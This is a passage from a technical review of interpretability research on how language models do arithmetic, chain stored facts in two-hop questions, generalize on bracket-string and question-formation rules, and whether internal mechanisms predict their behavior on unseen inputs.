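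The same feature is active in texts that contain no written sum. To predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, the model has to add 36 to 1959, and the feature for 6 and 9 helps it get 1995. When researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The stored entry covers only one pair of digits, but the model uses it wherever it needs to add them, including in tables of astronomical measurements, so the entry is much more general than a memorized sum such as "36 + 59 = 95".

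Combining correct cues can also produce wrong answers in tasks other than addition. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A sound method converts both quantities to the same unit. The models' preferences fitted a cruder method better. In that method, the fact that 110 is more than 1.2 counts for the first quantity, the fact that a meter is more than a centimeter counts for the second, and the stronger cue determines the answer. Both cues are true, but neither is enough to show which quantity is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close.

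When one Qwen3 model compared metric lengths, the directions of the two cues alone explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, while the two lengths converted to a common scale explained 69%. Among close comparisons, the cue directions explained 76% and the converted lengths 4%. Part of this wider gap is expected, because the true difference hardly varies among close comparisons. But changing the model's internal values for the two cues also shifted its answers more effectively than changing its values for the converted lengths.

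### Measurements with and without written steps

Larger models make similar mistakes on longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. The strongest models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, and its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

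Two kinds of error account for 87.9% of the addition mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model lines up the numbers wrongly, as if one had extra zeros at the end. In the second, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In both cases the models combine digits incorrectly, though they seem to add the individual digits correctly. GPT-5, which mainly made the first kind of error, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three, so at other lengths the last group is shorter.

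Errors at close carries behaved roughly like independent accidents. If a model goes wrong at each close carry with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. With an error rate of only 1% at each, the model gets 86% of such sums right. Accuracy can therefore fall on longer numbers even if the model uses the same slightly unreliable method at every length, because longer sums give it more chances to make an error. The parity network instead fails because it has no entry for some of the counts in its inputs.

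Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on multiplying numbers of up to four digits without written steps. The errors did not cluster around close carries. But when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity. A digit is determined by its parity and its remainder after division by 5, so in these errors the model usually got the parity right and the remainder wrong. That would fit a representation that encodes remainders after division by 2 and by 5 separately, although Bolton and colleagues did not examine the model's internals. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4, which got far fewer products right.

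When a model writes out its steps, it no longer has to guess a carry before computing it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measured written-out addition at three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Among the controlled sets, accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry runs through every digit, the worst case for a one-digit lookahead. It was lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits look likely to produce a long chain of carries but don't. A model that reliably followed the school method would do at least as well on the second kind as on the first, so these models seem to rely partly on what the digits look like, even when they write out the steps.

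## Combining stored facts to answer new questions

Answering a question that chains two facts requires both stored facts and a rule for combining them. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model needs two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It has to memorize both, because no rule produces either one. The rule for combining them is the same for every such question: look up the first fact, then use its answer to look up the second. Researchers call these two-hop questions, and they call the entity that links the two facts, here Michelle, the bridge entity.

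A correct answer doesn't show that a model used the procedure, because it may have stored the answer to the whole question. To rule this out, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each of these leads to another random entity, which makes 40,000 facts. For entities $h$, $b$ and $t$ and relations $r_1$ and $r_2$, the rule is

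$$(h, r_1, b) \;\text{ and }\; (b, r_2, t) \;\Rightarrow\; (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

This world contains 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop questions. A lookup table needs an entry for each one, but applying the rule requires only the stored facts.

### Facts that never appear in a chain

Wang and colleagues reserved 2,000 of the 40,000 facts (5%). The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only the other 38,000. The in-distribution test used new combinations of facts that had each appeared in other two-hop training questions. Each question in the out-of-distribution test combined two reserved facts.

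An eight-layer transformer was trained on about 274,000 two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, at a ratio of 7.2 questions per fact. Its training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 updates, when its accuracy on the in-distribution test had not yet exceeded 9.2%. Test accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many updates. On reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after two million updates.

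The length of the delay depended on the number of two-hop questions per fact. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping that ratio fixed did not change the delay. Circuit efficiency explains both results. With $A$ facts and $\phi$ two-hop questions per fact, a memorizing circuit stores $(1+\phi)A$ answers, while the circuit that chains facts stores at most $2A$. The memorizing circuit therefore stores $8.2A$ answers at $\phi = 7.2$ and $19A$ at $\phi = 18$. Adding entities increases the totals for both circuits in proportion.

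Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two ideas seem compatible. The idea of a critical size relies on the assumption that the resources needed to implement the rule stay fixed as the data grows. Here, the rule depends on a store of facts that grows with the data.

### Why the second lookup fails

A transformer keeps an internal state for each word of its input and updates these states at every layer. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by reading these states through the output step, as Du and colleagues did, and by swapping in states from altered questions. For a question such as "Barack, wife, born in", the trained network's circuit has these steps:

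1. Layers 1 to 5 look up the first fact at the position of "wife". After layer 5, the state there represents Michelle.
2. The state at "born in" still represents only that relation.
3. Layers 6 to 8 combine the two states at the last position and look up the second fact, which gives 1964.

When the network had only just memorized its training data, the bridge entity was already present after layer 5 but had little effect on the answer. Its influence grew during the long delay that followed, as the upper layers learned the second lookup.

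Each layer has its own weights and runs only once per question, so layers 6 to 8 need their own copy of any fact that comes second in a chain (hence $2A$). Training creates that copy only if the fact came second in some training question, and the reserved facts never did. For questions about reserved facts, the network still found the right bridge entity, but the next fact it needed was stored in earlier layers, which had already run.

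Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested a network on chains that mixed reserved facts with others. The network eventually answered questions in which a reserved fact came first, but never those in which it came second. They then removed some facts in the main set from second place, but not first, in the training questions. The network failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts second, although it could still use them first.

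The first lookup is easier because a state in this kind of transformer depends only on the words up to that point. The network computes the same state at "wife" for the single fact "Barack, wife" as for the two-hop question, so training on the single fact also trains the first half of the chain. Even the first lookup worked only when most facts had appeared in chains, succeeding when 20% of the facts were kept out of chains and failing when 50% or 70% were.

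### Comparing two facts

The second task in Wang and colleagues' study also requires two facts per question, but neither lookup depends on the other. Each of 1,000 entities has a value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age. The network has to determine whether one entity is younger than, older than, or the same age as another. The researchers reserved 10% of the facts in the same way as before. The network again generalized only long after fitting its training data, but this time it also succeeded on the reserved facts.

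In this circuit, layers 1 to 5 look up both ages in parallel, each at its own entity's position. Layers 6 to 8 compare the two ages and produce the label. Only the lower layers store facts about entities, so a fact that the network learned in isolation is already stored where the circuit looks it up.

The upper layers could have produced this result with either a memorized table of pairs or a general rule for ordering numbers. Twenty values form only 400 ordered pairs, and the roughly 130,000 training comparisons cover each pair more than 300 times on average. The test introduced new facts about entities but no new values, so it can't show which method the upper layers use to compare values.

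In a harder version, the training data left out the reserved facts and included only some of the comparisons that involved them. The network got 99.3% of the new comparisons right, compared with about 33% for guessing. When tested directly, it could also produce most of the missing values, so it had worked out individual facts from the comparisons.

### Running the same layers again

If the upper layers fail because they lack a copy of the facts, giving them the same weights as the lower layers should help. Wang and colleagues made layers 5 to 8 share the weights of layers 1 to 4, and the network began to answer questions about reserved facts, although much later in training than it learned to answer in-distribution questions. Algorithmic alignment also suggests that sharing weights should help, since chaining facts means applying the same step twice.

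Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a block of four layers on the same task and varied how many times the network ran it. The network failed on reserved facts when it ran the block once. It succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the data with two runs, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two runs of the block, stayed at zero accuracy on these facts.

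Looped networks can also handle longer chains than those in training. In a smaller world of 200 entities, Kohli and colleagues introduced longer chains only after the network had learned shorter ones. One network needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four facts, but few more updates to reach 19. Another, which ran its block eight times during training, learned chains of up to 16 facts and solved chains of up to 24 when it ran the block more times. Too many runs made its answers worse, as the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor grew and then shrank. An exact procedure's answer would not change after it had finished, so these networks have learned something less reliable.

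### Fast grokking and fake grokking

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, examined whether training long after the data has been fitted makes a weight-sharing transformer better at chaining facts. They used the same kind of world, with 40,000 facts, 5% of them reserved. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, the correct bridge entity began to appear in its middle layers for questions about reserved facts. The network then learned to use that entity for the second lookup, and its accuracy leveled off only after a million updates.

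He and colleagues made this much faster by adding two-hop training questions that paired each reserved fact with an ordinary one, with the reserved fact first in some questions and second in others. The test questions, which paired two reserved facts, were still new. Within 300,000 updates, the network was answering them, and whenever it was right, the correct bridge entity appeared in its middle layers. They conclude that the network develops the path early, for facts that appear in chains, and then slowly connects the remaining facts to it, rather than developing a new kind of reasoning during the long delay. The comparison isn't quite even, because the added questions mean that the network is tested on new pairings of facts already used in chains, rather than on facts never used in chains.

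When He and colleagues added only the questions with a reserved fact in second place, test accuracy still rose after a delay, as in grokking, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. They call this fake grokking.

That label depends on a method with known weaknesses. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the relevant state of their network 92% of the time during the memorization phase, before the network could answer any new kind of two-hop question. So an entity can be readable without being useful to the network, and a network might also represent an entity in a form that the method can't read. Teaching the two networks new facts gives stronger evidence that they differ.

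### Teaching new facts to a network that can chain

He and colleagues continued training on 2,000 new facts about existing entities. They mixed in 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions that those old facts could answer, but no two-hop questions that used the new facts.

Suppose a network has already stored Ann's birthplace, and the new fact is that Barack's neighbor is Ann. A network with the real circuit could often give the birthplace of Barack's neighbor as soon as it had learned who the neighbor was. But if Ann's birthplace was the new fact, the network identified Ann but failed to retrieve her birthplace. It needed either another long delay or many more training questions that used the new facts in chains. The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The network that took the fast route did as well as the one that took the slow route.

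This network uses the same weights for both lookups, so a missing copy can't explain the failure in the second step. He and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the two lookups may start from different representations of Ann. When the network learns her birthplace as a single fact, it starts from the word "Ann" in the input. In a chain, it starts from an internal state produced by the first lookup, which training shaped to make the network output "Ann". The two representations must be somewhat related, since the network can still use old facts about Ann in the second lookup, but they are apparently not close enough for a new fact learned from one to be available from the other.

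As long as the facts stay fixed, this circuit meets the definition of a general rule, because it applies one computation to hundreds of thousands of pairings and answers those it has never seen. But it can't chain just any facts the network knows. Each fact seems to need separate training before the second step can use it, much as each entry in a lookup table must be added separately. Calling a circuit "general" therefore makes little sense without specifying what is new in the test. For example, He and colleagues' circuit handles new pairings and even facts that training never paired, but it can't immediately use a newly learned fact as the second in a pair.

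Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, changed existing facts instead of adding new ones. If an edit gives Barack a different wife, the answer to where his wife was born should change too. Niu compared four kinds of network, with and without looping and with and without a separate memory that several layers could read. Looping or memory was enough for a network to start answering questions about reserved facts. After a successful edit to the first fact, the two-hop answers changed correctly in these shares of cases:

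| Network | Without shared memory | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Looped | 4–30% | 78–92% |

The looped network without memory could combine facts it had never combined before, but it usually failed to use an edited fact when combining it with others. The editing method may partly explain this failure, because a small change to the weights can make a network name a different wife without changing the state that the second lookup starts from. In the network with a memory, Niu could change the entry used to answer both kinds of question.

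### Chaining facts in large language models

Stored answers are much harder to rule out in large language models. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They found substantial evidence that models perform the first lookup, but strong evidence of the full chain for no more than 23% of the types. Wang and colleagues' circuit would produce this pattern.

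Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts that they could not have seen before, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that required combining the two facts, along with its answer. The models were then tested on such questions about 243 other pairs. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

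Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because the facts were in the wrong layers. They trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts. The model still failed to combine them, so storing each fact in the right layers is not enough. The researchers suspect a mismatch like the one described above, in which the model represents the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input.

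Models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when the first fact was invented and the second was real. After fine-tuning on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created her favorite language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had combined them perfectly. It scored about 20%, which is still more than stored answers can explain. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference. Results from He and colleagues suggest an explanation, since in both studies the new fact came first and the old one second.

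### Training a model to repeat the bridge entity

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the mismatch directly in a small GPT-2 model. They took the state that the model produced for "subject, first relation" and inserted it in place of the bridge entity in a question about the second fact. The model failed completely. They then added training examples whose input and correct output were both the bridge entity. With these examples, models otherwise trained only on single facts could answer two-hop questions. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified setting. Looped networks succeed without them, but those networks also train on two-hop questions.

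The resulting solution is often a shortcut, because even a model that cannot chain anything can learn it. Lin and colleagues' simplest model just adds up a score from each input word. For a subject $a$ and a possible answer $c$, the total is

$$W_{a,c} + W_{r_1,c} + W_{r_2,c}$$

Training on single facts teaches the model to favor the bridge entity as its output when given the subject, and the answer when given the bridge entity. The added examples also teach it to favor the bridge entity when given the bridge entity itself, so the subject and the bridge entity share an output. Training tends to produce weights that reuse such shared structure, so the model also comes to favor the answer directly from the subject.

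Adding scores works when each subject leads to only one answer. If a subject leads to nine, depending on the first relation, adding scores can't reliably pick the right one. Accuracy on two-hop questions was nearly perfect with one first relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine, both in the simple model and in several kinds of transformer. Weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the state after "subject, first relation" closer to the state for the bridge entity, which suggests that those models had moved toward real chaining.

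Pretrained models showed signs of the same shortcut. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned them on single facts, then prompted them with questions that left out the middle step, the author, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The models became more likely to name the author's birthplace, especially for two-hop questions they had learned to answer correctly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, also doubt that pretrained models work through a chain one fact at a time. In Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer to four-hop questions from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only from layer 5.6. If the answer is present before the bridge entity, the model can't have derived it from that entity. They saw no such reversal for two-hop questions. These averages, too, measure only when an entity becomes readable.

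### Recent models

Newer models are much better at combining facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and they had to answer without writing any reasoning. The questions combined unrelated facts so that stored answers would help little. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

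| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that end by counting from 1 to 300. The counting contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that the service it ran on hid some written reasoning, which could have raised its scores. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

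These models are also better at retrieving facts in parallel than at chaining them, as were Wang and colleagues' small transformers. Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numbers that the models had to recall, such as a person's age at death and an element's atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of the sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%.

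## Whether the internal mechanism predicts behavior on unseen inputs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers saw how a network behaved on new inputs and then looked inside it for the reason. Anyone who wants to know in advance whether a network is reliable has to examine it on familiar inputs first, predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and then check the prediction. Outputs alone provide only some of the information needed to make that prediction. Disagreement between separately trained networks is a sign that the training data didn't determine the answer, but it doesn't show which rule a particular network learned. Test accuracy doesn't show this either, since it rose in the fake-grokked network even though the expected mechanism never appeared.

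### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Let $b_j$ be the running balance, the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ symbols minus the number of closing ones. For a string of length $n$, the two candidate rules are

$$\text{counting: } b_n = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{nesting: } b_n = 0 \ \text{ and } \ b_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

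The counting rule only requires equal numbers of the two brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened.

| String | Running balance | Counting | Nesting | Kind of string in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | yes |
| `())))(` | 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2 | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject | no |
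| `)(()()` | −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject | no |

Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so either rule gave a perfect training score. Every network correctly classified at least 99% of held-out strings of these two kinds. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule, like the last two in the table. A network's nesting score is the share of these strings it rejects, which is 0% for pure counting and 100% for pure nesting.

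Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, they trained 15 networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every unseen string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all, so networks that learned the nesting rule usually learned it imperfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that networks fall into distinct groups, each following a rule, rather than spreading evenly between the two rules. That describes the one-layer networks well, but the three-layer networks varied enormously. Only 53% of all the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights,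 or only in the order of their data, could end up with scores more than 90 percentage points apart.

### A leftover check that matters only on new strings

A third group of 18 networks followed neither rule on the unseen strings. They accepted every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, which gave them a nesting score of about 55%. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks of that type.

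The networks can't have relied on the first symbol alone for ordinary strings, because that test accepts every valid string but also about half the invalid ones, and so would score only about 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the first-symbol test early in training and later suppressed it on ordinary strings, but not on the unseen kind. They call what remains a vestigial circuit. Other one-layer networks without weight decay often went through a phase with the same score of about 55% before they settled on counting, and the saved copies that could be checked were almost always using the first symbol. The evidence for a vestigial circuit is behavioral, since Li and colleagues did not trace it inside the networks.

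The same behavior could also come from a single rule that accepts a string if the counts are equal and it starts with an opening bracket. This rule gives the correct answer on every ordinary string. On the unseen strings the counts are always equal, so the first symbol determines the answer. If the networks learned this rule, they applied the same two checks to every string, and the first-symbol check affected the answer only on strings that training never included.

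Under either explanation, testing on ordinary strings can't reveal the extra check, because removing it wouldn't change any answers on those strings. Weight decay steadily penalizes such a circuit, which uses weights without lowering the training loss. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up counting.

Weight decay had a less uniform effect in deeper networks, pushing two-layer networks toward nesting and three-layer networks toward counting. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network learned nesting. This is consistent with the efficiency account of weight decay, since the solution that needs smaller weights can differ between architectures. Li and colleagues didn't measure the size of the weights each rule needed, so this explanation is untested here. But their result is a good reason not to assume that regularization always favors the rule a person would call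 simplest or the one they wanted.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

To apply the nesting rule, a network must detect whether the balance is negative anywhere in the string. A natural way is to compute the balance at every position in one layer and check for negative values in a later one, which may be why no one-layer network learned nesting.

Li and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that distinguish positions with a negative balance, which they call violations. They examined the attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. Let $a_j$ be the share of a head's attention that goes to position $j$. A head tracks violations in a string if there is a threshold $t$ such that

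$$a_j \ge t \ \text{ exactly when } \ b_j < 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad a_j \ge t \ \text{ exactly when } \ b_j \ge 0$$

For example, the head has to separate the last four positions of `())))(` from the first two. It counts as a hierarchical head if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

This test needs only ordinary strings. A network that only counts doesn't need to locate violations, so a network with a hierarchical head probably follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head had a nesting score above 50%. However, only 68% of the networks with a score above 50% had such a head. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with nearly even attention, which would not produce this pattern.

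Some of this success could come from depth and weight decay, which also predict the rule. Li and colleagues compared the methods using AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one test, they fitted each method on 150 randomly chosen networks and scored its predictions on the other 120. In a harder test, they held out all 30 networks with the same depth and weight decay and predicted their behavior after fitting on the rest.

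| Basis for the prediction | Random split | Unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks have already been tested, knowing how a network was trained is the best predictor of its behavior on unseen inputs. Otherwise, that knowledge is nearly useless, but the attention patterns are still informative, although 0.73 is far from certainty.

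The statistics in the middle row somewhat weaken the case for interpretation. They are crude measures, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them refers to nesting, yet they predict the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads do. However, a researcher needs other networks with known behavior to interpret these statistics, while a hierarchical head suggests nesting by itself.

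### When a predictive pattern works against the rule

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removes the patterns and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The result depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always favors violations. A sign-matching head favors them only if the balance is negative at the end of the string, and otherwise favors the other positions. Among the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

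Li and colleagues sorted the heads by how they behaved on the unseen strings. Removing the attention patterns lowered the nesting score of networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised the score of networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were therefore associated with the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. Ablating one head at a time had similar but weaker effects.

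This is plausibly because the unseen strings always end with a balance of zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions that look properly nested and largely ignores the violations. Spreading attention evenly includes the violations again. Li and colleagues leave open whether the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings or are a side effect of learning to nest. They rule out that the heads are leftovers like the first-symbol test, because weight decay made them more common.

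A sign-matching head can still be good evidence of nesting, since it can't respond to the balance at each position unless an earlier layer has computed it. The network may use that balance without relying on the head. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies link red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change their tolerance, but hair color still helps predict it.

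The suppressing effect would have been hard to predict from ordinary strings. On the unseen strings, 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favoring violations, while no violation-detecting head switched the other way. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behavior on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to lower the nesting score. Behavior on ordinary strings could have predicted which rule a network would follow, but not reliably what a particular head would do.

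Ablation on ordinary strings would not have revealed much about unseen ones either. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher might have concluded that the attention patterns were unimportant. Across networks, this drop had a correlation of just 0.24 with the effect on unseen strings. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on ordinary strings but fail on others. If so, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a part doesn't matter, unless the test includes the inputs of interest.

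### The same test with English questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers, each with about 19 million weights, trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because these were the same word in every training sentence.

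The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main one gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Again, all the networks were perfect on ordinary sentences but split into groups on the new ones. They had the same architecture and training settings, so the differences came essentially from the starting weights and the order of the data.

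This time the predictor was an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those favored the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of the networks that favored the rule, 85% had such a head. By these figures, roughly 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. About two thirds of all the networks followed the rule, so finding such a head raises the probability only moderately, to 76%. On held-out networks, the AUC-ROC was 0.76.

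The evidence from attention heads may be weaker here because the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences is also the first one. A head that only attends to the first auxiliary therefore passes the same test as one that attends to the main auxiliary. A head that tracks violations in bracket strings is much harder to explain by counting.

Ablating these heads changed the average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on ordinary sentences perfect. The test showed no sign that the heads supported or suppressed the rule. The reversal with the sign-matching heads therefore shows that such cases exist, but there is no evidence yet on how common they are.

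### Predicting whether a single answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a single network's internal state can predict if its answer to a new input will be right. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had already at least partly worked out.

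In one task, the network must name the person who appears only once in a short story. In "Ann and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a book to", the answer is Ann. The known mechanism has an intermediate variable, the position of the answer among the first two names. Here its value is "first", so the network outputs whichever name comes first.

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the network has really computed that variable:

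1. Collect stories that the network answers correctly, and find the part of its internal state that carries the position. Swapping this part between two stories should change the answer in the way the mechanism predicts. For this task it lies in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.
2. Run the network on the new story and copy out the same part of its state.
3. Insert the copy into the correctly answered stories, one at a time, and see whether each answer becomes the one that the copied position implies.

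For example, the network normally answers "Dana" to "Carl and Dana were working at the school. Carl decided to give a pen to". If the position copied from the story about Ann is "first", the answer should change to "Carl". With $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ as the internal states for the two stories, the network continues from

$$h = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{old}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{new}}$$

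where $Q^{\top}Q$ picks out the part that carries the position and $I - Q^{\top}Q$ keeps everything else. The score for the new story is the share of insertions that give the expected name. If 19 of 20 do, the network has probably computed a clear position and its answer is probably right. If only 11 do, the position is unclear, and any correct answer may have been luck.

Huang and colleagues say that, to get the expected name, the position can be taken either from the new story or from the network's own answer to it. Taking it from the story means solving the task independently, which is possible in a test like this but would make the prediction pointless in practice. Taking it from the answer avoids this, but a network that had clearly computed the wrong position could then pass the check.

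The other four tasks were judging whether a price lies within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues made ten changes that lowered the network's accuracy without changing the task. When they replaced the American names in the short stories with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, accuracy fell from 98% to 83%.

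The paper compares counterfactual simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the probability the network assigns to its output as a confidence score. The other is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the network's internal state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUC-ROC for one change per task, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

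| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that appears once, names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

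Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on unchanged prompts. On the unchanged price task, the probe scored 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. The probe had apparently learned to detect something that accompanies right answers when prices are in dollars.

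Confidence failed in a similar way on the country task. The prompt gave two examples of cities with their countries, and Huang and colleagues varied the country the examples came from. With examples from Vietnam, the network named the next city's country correctly 89% of the time, and confidence and the simulation both scored 0.93 at predicting whether its answer was correct. With examples from Suriname, the network's accuracy dropped to 72% and confidence's score fell to 0.739, while the simulation's stayed at 0.931.

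The method depends on how well researchers understand the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they are known to share is the one for picking an option from a list. Checking that a network picked an option properly gives little evidence of whether it knew the subject. On unchanged exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810.

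### Predictive signs and causes

The two studies seem to disagree about whether an internal feature has to cause a behavior to be a useful predictor of it. In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, a head could predict that a network would follow a rule even while working against that rule. Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted right answers on unchanged prompts, but few still did after a shift, and those few mostly had a causal effect on the output.

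Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Li and colleagues compare networks and predict which rule each one follows. A by-product can be a good sign of the rule if networks that learn the rule also tend to develop the by-product. Huang and colleagues compare inputs to a single network, where a by-product can easily persist after the computation has gone wrong. Even if the network has a part that can find the position, that part may fail on a particular story.

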